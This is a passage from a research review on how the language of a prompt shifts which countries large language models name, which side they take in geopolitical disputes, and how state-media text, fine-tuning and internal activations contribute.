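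Their main tests ran four models in English, Chinese and Japanese. One set of 105 questions asked for the names of people in various professions, such as "Name some writers that inspire you". Each answer had to contain ten names, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each person's nationality, ethnicity and region. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the 30 names from three answers.

Pooling answers from different languages can raise the entropy without making any single answer more varied. In an invented example, a model names ten singers per answer, all American when asked in English, all Chinese in Chinese and all Japanese in Japanese. Three English answers contain 30 Americans, so their entropy is 0. One answer in each language gives ten singers from each country and an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, though a user who asks once in Chinese still gets ten Chinese singers.

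Wang and colleagues compared their multilingual prompting method with English prompts that contained the same cultural cues. Both increased diversity, and adding the matching languages increased it further overall. Multilingual prompting also did better than raising the temperature to 1.3, asking the model to be diverse, or giving it personas with different professions. The researchers also collected three answers with each of these methods, so the advantage didn't come from asking more often.

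Prompting in the matching language also reduced the number of invented people. A model asked in English to answer as a Chinese speaker was more likely to produce plausible Chinese names that didn't belong to real singers than when prompted in Chinese. This suggests that a model can use some knowledge about Chinese singers more easily in Chinese, which would also help explain why it names more of them in that language.

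However, in preliminary experiments, translating the prompts without the cue about the assistant's language did not increase diversity. This seems to conflict with MAKIEval, where neutral prompts in different languages led to items from different countries. Different types of questions may explain the discrepancy. "Name some writers that inspire you" can be answered with a list of world-famous authors, while a story about someone's dinner needs a setting. Asking both kinds of question in the same languages, with and without the cue, would test this explanation.

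### Measuring which side a model takes

A model can name China often and describe it unfavourably, so attitudes need tests of their own.

Some models agree with almost any statement, so Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, put every statement to the models in two opposite forms. For example, one form is that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other is the reverse. The models answer on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers change the sign where necessary so that positive scores always favour the United States and negative scores favour China.

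| Model's behaviour | First form | Reversed form | Scores after sign change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | Agree | Agree | +1, −1 | 0 |
| Takes the American side | Agree | Disagree | +1, +1 | +1 |
| Takes the Chinese side | Disagree | Agree | −1, −1 | −1 |

The 11 models answered questions on seven topics, including Taiwan, trade and the South China Sea, in English and Mandarin. With two forms and 64 repetitions, there were 19,712 responses. Every model's answers shifted toward China's side in Mandarin. The average shift was −0.837 (95% interval −1.060 to −0.613), a little less than the distance between "agree" and "neutral". Shifts ranged from −0.49 to −1.32.

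Guey and colleagues repeated the test in Portuguese to check whether any language other than English would have the same effect. The average shift was only −0.12, and three of the 11 models didn't move toward China. Most of the Mandarin effect therefore seems specific to Mandarin.

The developer's country mattered about as much as the language, with a coefficient of −0.867 for Chinese-built models compared with American-built ones. Across both languages, the American-built models averaged +0.12 and the Chinese-built ones about −0.75. If switching from English to Mandarin shifted both groups by the overall average, the American-built models would score about the same in Mandarin (−0.30) as the Chinese-built ones in English (−0.33).

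Every topic places China and the United States at opposite ends of a single scale, so a shift toward China could equally be a shift away from the United States. The study also doesn't show what causes the shift. Guey and colleagues call it an association because they observed the models' answers without changing the training data.

### State media and answers in Chinese

Researchers have traced part of the difference between Chinese and English answers to text that the Chinese state writes or selects. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six linked studies. In one, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 about political leaders, institutions and systems in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which prompt had produced which answer, chose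 the one more favourable to the country or leader in question.

For 70 prompts about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as the more favourable one 75.3% of the time. For 191 prompts about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing. These figures don't measure how favourable an answer was, so even if both answers were critical, one could still be counted as more favourable.

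The researchers then used judge models to compare answers from four models. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The difference was larger in the bigger model from each company. The difference also appeared in answers to 952 questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, in chatbot logs and on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

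Waight and colleagues looked for a cause in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. That is 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web.

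An experiment showed that such text can change a model's answers. Researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. A copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction.

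The scripted news had its strongest effect in Chinese, but it also had an effect in Japanese and a weaker one in Korean. Both languages share some characters with Chinese, and models split text in all three into some of the same pieces, so training on one language can affect the others.

The experiment exaggerates what happens in ordinary training in at least one way, because it trained the model on the scripted articles last, and models tend to retain recent text best. Nobody outside the companies knows how much state media their commercial models were trained on, or at what stage. The case rests on three findings: state media text is in public training data, commercial models can complete distinctive phrases from it, and training on more of it shifts answers in the expected direction.

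The main audits used models from 2023 to early 2025, but the difference has persisted. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports that every current model the team tested still answers more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Newer models also complete phrases from state media much more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro is unusual because its answers strongly favour China in both languages.

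### Base models and the assistants built from them

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026), a study of smaller models, traces such preferences to a later stage of training. In it, Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with the assistants that developers had made from them. Their 79 scenarios describe disputes between two countries whose names can be swapped. In one scenario, a country shoots down another country's military aircraft after it enters its airspace. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should change its choice between the two questions, so the researchers kept only the 31 scenarios in which models usually did.

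The preference scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. A score of 0 is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, close to neutral, while the post-trained assistant scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved six of the seven model families in the direction expected from the developer's country, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

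This is consistent with the findings about state media. A model could learn to praise China's parliament from Chinese news without learning to take China's side when an aircraft strays across a border. Bladon and Bent also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other topics on which Chinese state media are most insistent. And a base model may have preferences that don't show when it has to choose between two letters.

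The effect of language was less consistent than in Guey and colleagues' test. The table shows how much each model moved toward China when the scenarios were in Chinese instead of English.

| Model family | Developer's country | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | +0.13 | +0.61 |
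| GLM 4 9B | China | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | +0.13 | −0.99 |

Five of the seven assistants moved toward China, but that split could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.45). Their average shift was also not reliably larger than the base models' (*p* = 0.66). Bladon and Bent therefore don't claim that Chinese prompts generally strengthen the preferences that post-training creates.

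The base models are more uniform, with all seven moving toward China, mostly by a small amount. If the directions were random, all seven would agree only once in 64 tries, so language may already have some effect before post-training. But Claude translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and a model may respond to that style as well as to the language.

The clearest effect was in French. Mistral's assistant scored −1.46 for France in English, or about 4 to 1 against, and +0.45 in French, or about 1.6 to 1 in favour. This looks like a French model favouring France in French, but it is only one model, and the measurement is shaky because the assistant gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers in English, compared with 60% in French.

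### Studies that found little change

For *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov and colleagues wrote opposing accounts of each of 109 historical events, such as the First Opium War, from the viewpoints of two countries involved. Four models had to choose one account, both or neither, and they seldom changed their choice when the prompt's language changed.

The published percentages support this for China overall. China was a party in 62 events, which gives 248 choices across the four models. The models chose the Chinese account 80 times in English (32%) and 87 times in Chinese (35%). Most of the difference comes from the 14 events between China and the United States, where the models chose the Chinese account 11 times out of 56 in English and 16 times in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini's choices of the Chinese account in these events rose from three to six. With so few events, the increase could be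 chance, but the study also can't rule out a moderate effect on disputes between these two countries.

Showing the model both countries' accounts before it chooses probably reduces the influence of language, because the model has less need to draw on what it learned from text in either language. Waight and colleagues instead asked open questions, so the models had to supply the arguments themselves.

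Prompt language also had little effect in a study of newer models. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rate the power of the state and of society from 0 to 10 in each period of a country's history. Songhori then repeated this for five countries in a language tied to each, such as Persian for Iran and Chinese for China. The ratings typically changed by 0.3 to 0.5 points, less than the differences between models, and the timing of rises and falls stayed almost the same.

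This is weaker evidence about attitudes than it might seem, because a high score for state power is neither praise nor criticism, and a detailed scoring guide left the models less room for judgement. The models also often wrote their reasoning in English despite the translated prompts. Songhori notes that they may have relied on much the same knowledge whatever the language of the prompt.

### Which effects resemble own-country naming

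Prompt language affects the origin of the foods, books and songs that models name in much the same way as it affects which countries they name. The effect appears when the prompt doesn't specify a country, and specifying one largely overrides it. Both results could have the same cause, since Turkish text presumably mentions Turkey and Turkish dishes more often than English text does.

Unlike names, a model's attitudes toward a country do not always shift in its favour when the prompt is in its language. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in that language and in English. In countries where the state controls the media more tightly, answers in the local language were more favourable than those in English. In countries with the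 freest press, including Norway and Denmark, local-language answers were about as favourable as English ones, or slightly less so.

The pattern disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so these languages don't make models more positive about governments in general. In the repeat with current models, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable the local-language answers were. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much independent text exists in their languages, so the correlation alone can't establish the cause.

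Naming doesn't seem to depend on press freedom in this way. In CROQ, the own-country share was much higher in German than in Chinese or Russian. Chinese prompts made several models more favourable to Russia and North Korea, where Chinese isn't an official language. This makes sense if models repeat the views of Chinese media, which tend to treat both governments as partners, but a preference for a language's own countries can't explain it.

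Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asked ten models 63 questions in 11 languages. The questions came from two international surveys and covered topics such as religion, work and social tolerance. Changing the language changed the answers and brought them somewhat closer to those of people in the corresponding country. Telling the models to answer from that country's perspective brought the answers closer than changing the language did, and this instruction worked no better in the local language than in English.

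As with the explicit-implicit localization gap, naming a country has more effect than the prompt's language alone. But while a model can write about whichever country a prompt names, the values in its answers moved only part of the way toward that country's. Whatever the language or instructions, the answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

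Japan's place on this list probably has little to do with its lead in CROQ. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics, which would put them close to the survey answers of any country whose averages are near the middle of the scale.

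## How training data and fine-tuning produce the preference

Models probably learn to connect a language with the countries where it is spoken from their training text, because people write disproportionately about the places where they live. Fine-tuning then changes which countries a model names and how many answers it lists. Most of the evidence about training text is indirect, and nobody seems to have measured how often models name a language's own countries before and after fine-tuning, except in English.

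### How a language can shift the probabilities

A base model learns to predict text, so when it continues a Greek sentence, it should name countries about as often as similar Greek text does. Bayes' rule shows what this depends on:

P(country | language) = P(language | country) × P(country) / P(language).

Here P(country) is the share of all training passages, in any language, that are about the country. P(language | country) is the share of passages about that country written in the given language. Dividing by P(language), the language's share of all passages, makes the results sum to 1.

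Suppose a collection contains passages about the customs of only three countries. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Country | Share of all passages | Of these, in English | Of these, in Greek | Probability given English | Probability given Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 95% | 0.2% | 77% | 3% |
| Japan | 30% | 40% | 0.1% | 16% | 1% |
| Greece | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7% | 96% |

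For Greek, the three products are 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0012 for the United States, 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 for Japan and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for Greece. They add up to 0.0415, so a Greek prompt raises the probability of Greece from 10% to 0.04 / 0.0415 = 96%. An English prompt changes the probabilities much less, because people write about all three countries in English.

This result depends on what the text in a language is about, not on how much of it there is. If the collection had ten times as much Greek text, with the same mix of countries, Greece would still account for 96% of the Greek passages.

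Real models differ from this example because they use what they learn in one language when writing in another. A model trained on very little Greek text might rely on English text and name the United States more often than the example suggests. The model in the example also clearly favours the United States in English, whereas CROQ's models named Japan more often. The mix of countries in the training text is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

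### What text in different languages is about

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Wikipedia, which has a separate edition for each language. Hecht and Gergle (2009), in *Measuring Self-Focus Bias in Community-Maintained Knowledge Repositories*, compared 15 editions as they stood in autumn 2008, with almost 9 million articles in all. They used map coordinates to find articles about places, then counted how many links from other articles led to places in each country. Their self-focus ratio is

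links to the top country where people widely speak the language / links to the top country where they don't.

The English edition had 1,366,261 links to places in the United States and 189,698 to places in France, the most-linked non-English-speaking country, a ratio of 7.2. Finland has 5 million people, yet the Finnish edition had more than twice as many links to places there as to places in the United States. In 12 of the 15 editions, the ratio was above 1. The exceptions were Dutch, Swedish and Portuguese, where the home country came second or third.

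This must be true if the training-text account is correct, but the ratio doesn't predict the own-country share very well. Nine of the languages are also in CROQ.

| Language | Self-focus ratio, 2008 | Own-country share in CROQ |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 31% |
| Japanese | 6.4 | 59% |
| German | 6.3 | 70% |
| French | 4.2 | 56% |
| Catalan | 2.9 | 72% |
| Russian | 2.6 | 36% |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 66% |
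| Chinese | 1.2 | 48% |
| Portuguese | 0.3 | 73% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.37, although one would expect it to be positive. Removing English and Portuguese changes it to +0.36, so nine languages are too few to show how the two are related. The comparison is also crude. Links to places are not the same as text about customs, Wikipedia is only a small part of what models train on, and Hecht and Gergle suspect that an automated editing program may have distorted the Portuguese figure. The ratio is, however, consistent with the much higher own-country share in German than in Russian, which the amount of text can't explain.

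Beyond places, *Mining cross-cultural relations from Wikipedia* (2014) found self-focus in how editions cover European cuisines. It was especially strong for Bulgaria, Catalonia and Hungary, but small or moderate for some other communities. Readers concentrated on their own cuisine even more than editors did. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) presumes that such differences affect how well models trained on Wikipedia handle different topics, but doesn't test this.

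Newer studies confirm that the places mentioned in text vary with the language. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched the captions and descriptions of Wikipedia images for names of countries, nationalities and cities. The United States accounted for 20.0% of the identified references in English but 8.5% in a balanced sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. They pooled the four languages, so their result doesn't show whether the German captions favour Germany.

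The ten largest economies still received 53.5% of the references in that sample, which Nayeem and Rafiei take as a sign that economic concentration persists across languages. However, self-focus could explain part of this figure, because France, Germany and Japan are among the ten. Repeating the count in Swahili or Bengali would help separate the two explanations.

English text comes from many countries. *AboutMe* (2024) searched the "about" pages of English-language websites for place names and found at least one country for 63% of the sites. The most frequent were the United States, Britain, India, Canada and Australia, followed by China and Germany, where English isn't an official language. Japan was not among the top ten. These figures mostly show where the websites are based, and a website based in Canada may well have pages about Japan.

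In some languages with little text, a relatively large share of it comes from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of pages from state media in FineWeb-2, a public collection of web text in many languages. The share was 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 6.8% in Khmer, compared with 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese.

State media probably write a lot about their own country, so they may strengthen the link between a small language and one place. Turkey ranks 11th by number of state media pages in English but second in the other languages, and Hungary ranks 25th in English but seventh in the others, which suggests that these outlets use their own languages mainly for domestic news.

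### Why a correlation with the amount of text is not enough

In CROQ, the own-country share tends to be higher in languages with less text, but this doesn't show that text about a language's own countries causes models to name them. In the Bayes example, the mix of countries within the text matters and the amount of text doesn't. The amount and the mix are probably related in practice, because people write in large languages such as English and French for readers in many countries, but write in Assamese mostly for readers in and around Assam.

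The correlation would also look much the same if developers had trained their models to guess the user's country from the prompt language, since that guess is easier in Assamese than in English.

Common Crawl is also only a rough guide to what models train on. According to *MEXA* (2024), developers rarely publish the full language mix of their training data. Llama 2 is an exception, and only 27 languages had a share above 0.005% in its data. For models trained mainly on English, the language mix of the training data correlates with that of the web but isn't the same.

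Researchers also can't use a collection's language labels to determine which countries it represents. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of the countries that language datasets represent, doesn't assign a country to a dataset just because it is in English, Spanish, Arabic or Swahili. Assigning the dataset to every country where people speak the language would greatly overstate how well the data cover those countries. A label such as "Egyptian Arabic" is specific enough to suggest Egypt, but the catalogue still marks the country as inferred.

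A better test would be to compare how often the training text in each language mentions each country with how often the model names that country when prompted in that language. An even stronger test would be to train two copies of a model on the same amount of Greek text, but with fewer passages about Greece in the second copy's text. If the explanation is right, the second copy should name Greece less often when prompted in Greek.

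### From base model to assistant in English

To find out when the preferences arise, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put CROQ's 1,320 English questions to eight base models and the assistants built from them. Most of the assistants named more countries than their base models did but spread their references less evenly.

The last column of the table combines both measures into an effective number of countries. If a model names *n* countries with a normalized entropy of *E*, the effective number is *n* to the power *E*, which is how many countries would give the same spread if the model named them all equally often. For Llama 3.1 8B, it falls from 109^0.78 ≈ 39 to 174^0.66 ≈ 30.

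| Model | Countries named (base → assistant) | Normalized entropy | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 → 174 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 39 → 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 117 → 174 | 0.79 → 0.65 | 43 → 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 91 → 160 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 39 → 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 147 → 150 | 0.71 → 0.62 | 35 → 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 142 → 118 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 25 → 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 144 → 127 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 27 → 18 |
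| Gemma 2 9B | 95 → 136 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 24 → 33 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80 → 154 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 29 → 40 |

Entropy rose slightly in Gemma 2 9B, although Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that it fell in every model. The effective number of countries rose in both Gemma models because they named many more countries after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore narrowed the spread of countries in six of the eight models, but not in the two from Google.

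References to Japan rose in all eight models, from an average of 148 in the base models to 341 in the assistants. Average references to France fell from 53 to 23, to Mexico from 34 to 14 and to Russia from 26 to 3. The change for the United States is less clear. References to it rose in four models and fell in the other four, including all three Qwen models. The average rose from 299 to 343, but the base models failed to name a country 243 times on average, compared with 13 times for the assistants. Per 100 answers that named a country, references to the United States fell from 28 to 26, while references to Japan rose from 14 to 26.

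A stronger preference for countries where English is official does not explain the narrowing either. References to the United States, India and Britain together averaged 486 before fine-tuning and 474 after it, or 37% and 36% of prompts. The published figures leave out Canada, Australia and other English-speaking countries, but they suggest that fine-tuning made the models favour Japan in English and barely changed the share of references to countries where English is official.

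Whether references to China rose or fell depended on the developer. They rose in all three assistants from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 32 to 310 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and fell in all five of the others. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues that fine-tuning makes models alike wherever they come from. The rise in Qwen 2.5 7B is consistent with the finding that this model came to favour China in disputes only after post-training. The preference may not have lasted, since the newer Qwen3-Next named China less often than some American models in CROQ's main test.

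The OLMo models show where in post-training the change happens, because their developers also release the version that has only had supervised fine-tuning. The table gives each figure for the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and the finished assistant.

| Model | References to Japan | References to the United States | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 → 130 → 163 | 97 → 520 → 566 | 0.84 → 0.63 → 0.64 |
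| OLMo 2 32B | 61 → 361 → 221 | 216 → 390 → 368 | 0.77 → 0.65 → 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 → 395 → 478 | 186 → 212 → 171 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 → 453 → 386 | 186 → 213 → 289 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.68 |

In every row, entropy changed most during supervised fine-tuning. Later training reversed half of the drop in OLMo 2 32B and had little effect on the other three models. The two OLMo 3 models share a base model, so the table covers only three base models.

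The base models also received a different prompt from the other models, which could account for some of the difference between them. It probably doesn't explain most of the shift, because the finished OLMo assistants favoured the same two countries with either prompt. The researchers discarded answers in which a base model copied a country from the solved examples in its prompt, and more than 600 of the 1,320 answers from the OLMo 3 base model ended up without a country.

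It is unclear why supervised fine-tuning would favour Japan. The example answers might mention Japan often, but Fernandez de Landa and colleagues didn't examine them. Fine-tuning might also just make models give their most likely answer more often. If a base model gives Japan a probability of 0.3 on many questions about customs, and no other country more than 0.2, this could turn a narrow lead on each question into a large lead overall, even if the example answers never mention Japan. Checking the base model's probabilities on each question would show whether Japan already had such leads.

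### Longer lists of answers in other languages

LocQA covers languages other than English, and its comparison is better controlled. Mor-Lan and colleagues gave base models and assistants the same three example questions with answers, about the sum of 2 and 2, the largest ocean and the planet closest to the Sun. None of these questions points to a country. The models were open and had 4 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

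In every model family, the assistants had higher US scores than the base models. Larger models also scored higher, both before and after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning tended to reduce the imbalance between countries that share a language, such as Brazil and Portugal.

Longer lists can produce both changes at once. For example, when asked in Portuguese about the currency, a base model might answer "real", while the assistant might answer "the real in Brazil, the euro in Portugal and the dollar in the United States".

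| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the US score | 0 | 1 |
| Regional score, Brazil | 2 | 1 |
| Regional score, Portugal | 0 | 1 |
| Average distance from 1 | 1 | 0 |

The assistant's list no longer has an imbalance between Brazil and Portugal, and it now includes an American answer, but the assistant is no less likely to mention Brazil than before.

Mor-Lan and colleagues tested this explanation by counting how many different valid answers a model gives per question. Every assistant gave more than its base model. The larger the increase, the more the US score rose (*r* = 0.95). The increase was much more weakly correlated with the reduction in imbalance between countries (*r* = 0.47, *p* = 0.146), and with only about a dozen pairs of models, that correlation could be due to chance.

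The first correlation may partly result from how the two quantities are measured. If the count of valid answers includes the American answer, adding that answer raises both the count and the US score. Recounting without it would show whether models that list more local answers also add the American one more often.

Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns models from "local simulators", which commit to one local answer, into "global observers", which list several. They call the higher US score a "cultural alignment tax", a drawback of making models better at following instructions. The drawback is smaller than the name suggests if the list includes the right local answer, as it did in most of the responses where a fine-tuned model gave a wrong American answer.

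### How the two comparisons fit together

CROQ suggests that fine-tuning narrows a model's choice of countries, while LocQA suggests that fine-tuning makes models list more answers. These findings are compatible because only CROQ makes the model choose a place. When a fine-tuned model has to choose in English, it picks a few prominent countries more often than the base model does.

The two tests give different results for the United States. Fine-tuning raised the US score in every LocQA family, but in CROQ half of the assistants named the United States less often than their base models. LocQA's US score excludes English, while CROQ's comparison uses only English, so the difference could come from the language or from the lists. These results are not enough to conclude that fine-tuning makes models favour the United States in general.

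Neither comparison shows when in training a model begins to name Germany in German or India in Hindi. CROQ's base models answered only in English. LocQA's base models answered in other languages too, but the US score covers only the American answer, and the regional score compares only countries that share a language. A model answering in German could name Japan more often, and Germany, Austria and Switzerland less often, without changing its regional score, as long as all three fell by the same proportion.

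At least part of the preference seems to arise before fine-tuning. The older model mBERT, which had no post-training, favoured Germany when filling in a missing country in German text and Italy in Italian text.

Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, found a similar link in the other direction, from country to language. They had base models continue phrases such as "However, in Spain" in eight languages, while boosting the parts of the model that respond most to mentions of a second country. One model, BLOOM, switched to another language in about 6% of its sentences. When an English phrase named Colombia and the boosted country was Argentina, roughly half of the continuations were in Spanish. The same happened when a French phrase named Cuba and the boosted country was Chile.

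By Bayes' rule, if mentioning Colombia makes Spanish more likely, then Spanish also makes a mention of Colombia more likely. But this kind of association doesn't explain some of the models' switches between languages, such as from Russian to English after a mention of Japan. Words that two languages share, such as "in", also made switching easier. The models were very small by current standards; BLOOM had 560 million parameters.

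Faisal and Anastasopoulos also found that base models over-represent powerful countries. The United States accounted for about 11.5% of the people, places and other named things in the generated text. In all eight languages, the ten most frequent countries took up a larger share than they did in news articles. So the concentration on a few countries exists before fine-tuning, which can make it stronger and change which countries benefit.

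Results in low-resource languages also suggest that the own-country preference starts before fine-tuning. Developers probably have few example answers in Assamese or Sundanese, yet models name the countries where these languages are spoken more often when prompted in them than in English. Fine-tuning in English could still contribute by teaching a model to treat the prompt language as a clue to where the user lives. Bladon and Bent trace models' attitudes toward countries mainly to post-training, but models could learn which countries to name at a different stage.

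Asking CROQ's questions in German, Hindi and Hausa at each stage of a multilingual model's training would largely show which stage produces the preference. The solved examples given to the base model would have to avoid naming countries, as LocQA's do. If the base model already names Germany in most of its German answers, the pretraining text is enough to produce the preference. If its German answers are spread over many countries and the fine-tuned version's are not, most of the preference comes from post-training.

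## How language and country context act inside the model

GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese about the colour of a pumpkin, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) use these answers in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* to show that a model can contain a local fact but not give it when the prompt language is the only clue to the country.

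In a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, the prompt language and a stated country both took effect a little past the middle of the model, but the stated country had a much stronger effect. The weaker effect of language seems to conflict with CROQ, where 66% of the time models named a country in which the prompt language is official. The results probably differ because CROQ makes the model write down a country, whereas the pumpkin question doesn't.

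### The explicit-implicit localization gap

Veselovsky and colleagues wrote each question in four versions.

| Prompt language | Country not stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | "In which city do I most likely live?" | "I live in Turkey. In which city do I most likely live?" |
| Turkish | The same question in Turkish | The same question in Turkish, with the country |

The model had to choose between two options, such as Chicago and Istanbul. Other questions asked for the user's likely name or about local food, laws and customs. The test has nearly 12,000 questions about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States, and guessing would give the local answer half the time. The explicit-implicit localization gap is

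P(local answer | English question, country stated) − P(local answer | translated question, country not stated).

The gap measures how much better it works to state in English that the user lives in Turkey, for example, than to write the prompt in Turkish. It was 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. The gap was also smaller for the larger Llama 3.1 model, at 20 points with 70 billion parameters compared with 37 with 8 billion. The largest gap was 68 points, for the multilingual model Aya 8B in Bengali.

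The formula changes the language and the country statement at the same time, so a model that handles Bengali poorly will have a large gap even if it uses Bengali as a clue to the country. Comparing the two Bengali versions of each question would avoid this problem.

GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions that gave no country. Declining seems a reasonable response to "Which of the following names is most likely to be my name?", but the analysis includes these cases, which makes the model look worse at localization.

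For Gemma 2 9B, language was a weak clue to the user's country, even in English. When English questions gave no country, the model chose the American option 60% of the time, compared with 90% when the prompt said the user lived in the United States. In Russian, the share of Russian answers was 55% without a stated country and 86% with one, so the model didn't treat every user as American.

Adding a single local word greatly reduced the gap in all the models and languages. Veselovsky and colleagues put one of four words before each question, such as "baklava", "Istanbul", "lira" or "nazar" (an amulet against the evil eye) for Turkey. Some of these words come close to naming the country, and "Istanbul" may be the answer to a question about cities. Still, users often mention a local food or currency, so the gap is probably smaller in real conversations than in test questions without such words.

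### Swapping activations between prompts

A model processes text through a stack of layers (42 in Gemma 2 9B). At each layer, every piece of the text has an activation, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer uses the activations of the text so far to compute a result, which it adds to them. After the last layer, the activation of the final piece determines the probabilities for the next word.

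Activation patching replaces an activation from one prompt with an activation from another, to find out which layers carry the information that changes the answer. Veselovsky and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They ran a Russian question with options labelled A and B, and saved the activation of its final piece at one layer.
2. They ran the English version, "A common name here is (1) George, (2) Sergey", to which the model would normally answer "1".
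3. At the same layer, they replaced the English prompt's final activation with the saved one and let the remaining layers run.
4. They recorded the probabilities of "1", "2" and the lettered answer, then repeated the procedure at other layers.

The different labels make the result easier to interpret. If the model still answers "1", the swap had no effect. If it answers with a letter, it has copied the Russian prompt's whole answer. If it answers "2", something from the Russian prompt has led it to choose Sergey, but it is still using the English prompt's labels.

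Swaps in early layers changed little, because later layers read the English prompt again and overwrote the inserted activation. Swaps in late layers mostly produced the lettered answer. Swaps in the layers between made the local answer in the English prompt's own format more likely, and this effect peaked from about layer 23 to layer 30.

Veselovsky and colleagues also swapped activations between two prompts in the same language, only one of which stated the country. The peak appeared in the same layers and was higher. They conclude that language and stated country may work through the same mechanism, but that language often provides too little context.

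A peak in the same layers does not prove a shared mechanism, since the same layers can perform different calculations. The saved activation might also contain the answer "Sergey" rather than anything about Russia. But the location of the peak seems fairly reliable. *YaPO* (2026) repeated the procedure with questions about Egypt and Morocco, and the best layer in Gemma 2 9B was again in this range, at layer 28.

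### Adding a country to the activations

Steering tests more directly whether the model has a general signal for a country. Researchers take the average activation for prompts that state a country and subtract the average for the same prompts without it. The result is a steering vector:

*v* = average activation with the country − average activation without it.

They then add the vector to the activations while the model answers a prompt that states no country:

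new activation = old activation + α*v*.

The number α sets the strength. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the average activation is (3, 1) with the country and (1, 2) without it, so *v* is (2, −1). With α = 2, adding α*v* changes an activation of (0, 4) to (4, 2). The prompt and the model's parameters stay the same.

A vector averaged over many questions can't contain the answer to any one of them, so a successful vector is better evidence of a country signal than patching is. Veselovsky and colleagues built one vector using only questions about people's names. It raised the share of local answers from 43% to 67% on questions about cities, and from 56% to 64% on questions about food, traditions and laws. On a fourth set, CulturalBench, it made little difference (75% to 77%).

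The vectors also worked across languages. Adding a vector built from English prompts to prompts in other languages made local answers more common, and subtracting it made American answers more common.

Veselovsky and colleagues also tested a shared vector that excluded the country being tested. For Russian prompts, for example, they averaged the vectors for the other four countries. The table shows the share of local answers on questions with five options, one per country, so guessing would give 20%.

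| Country | Language only | Shared vector | Country's own vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

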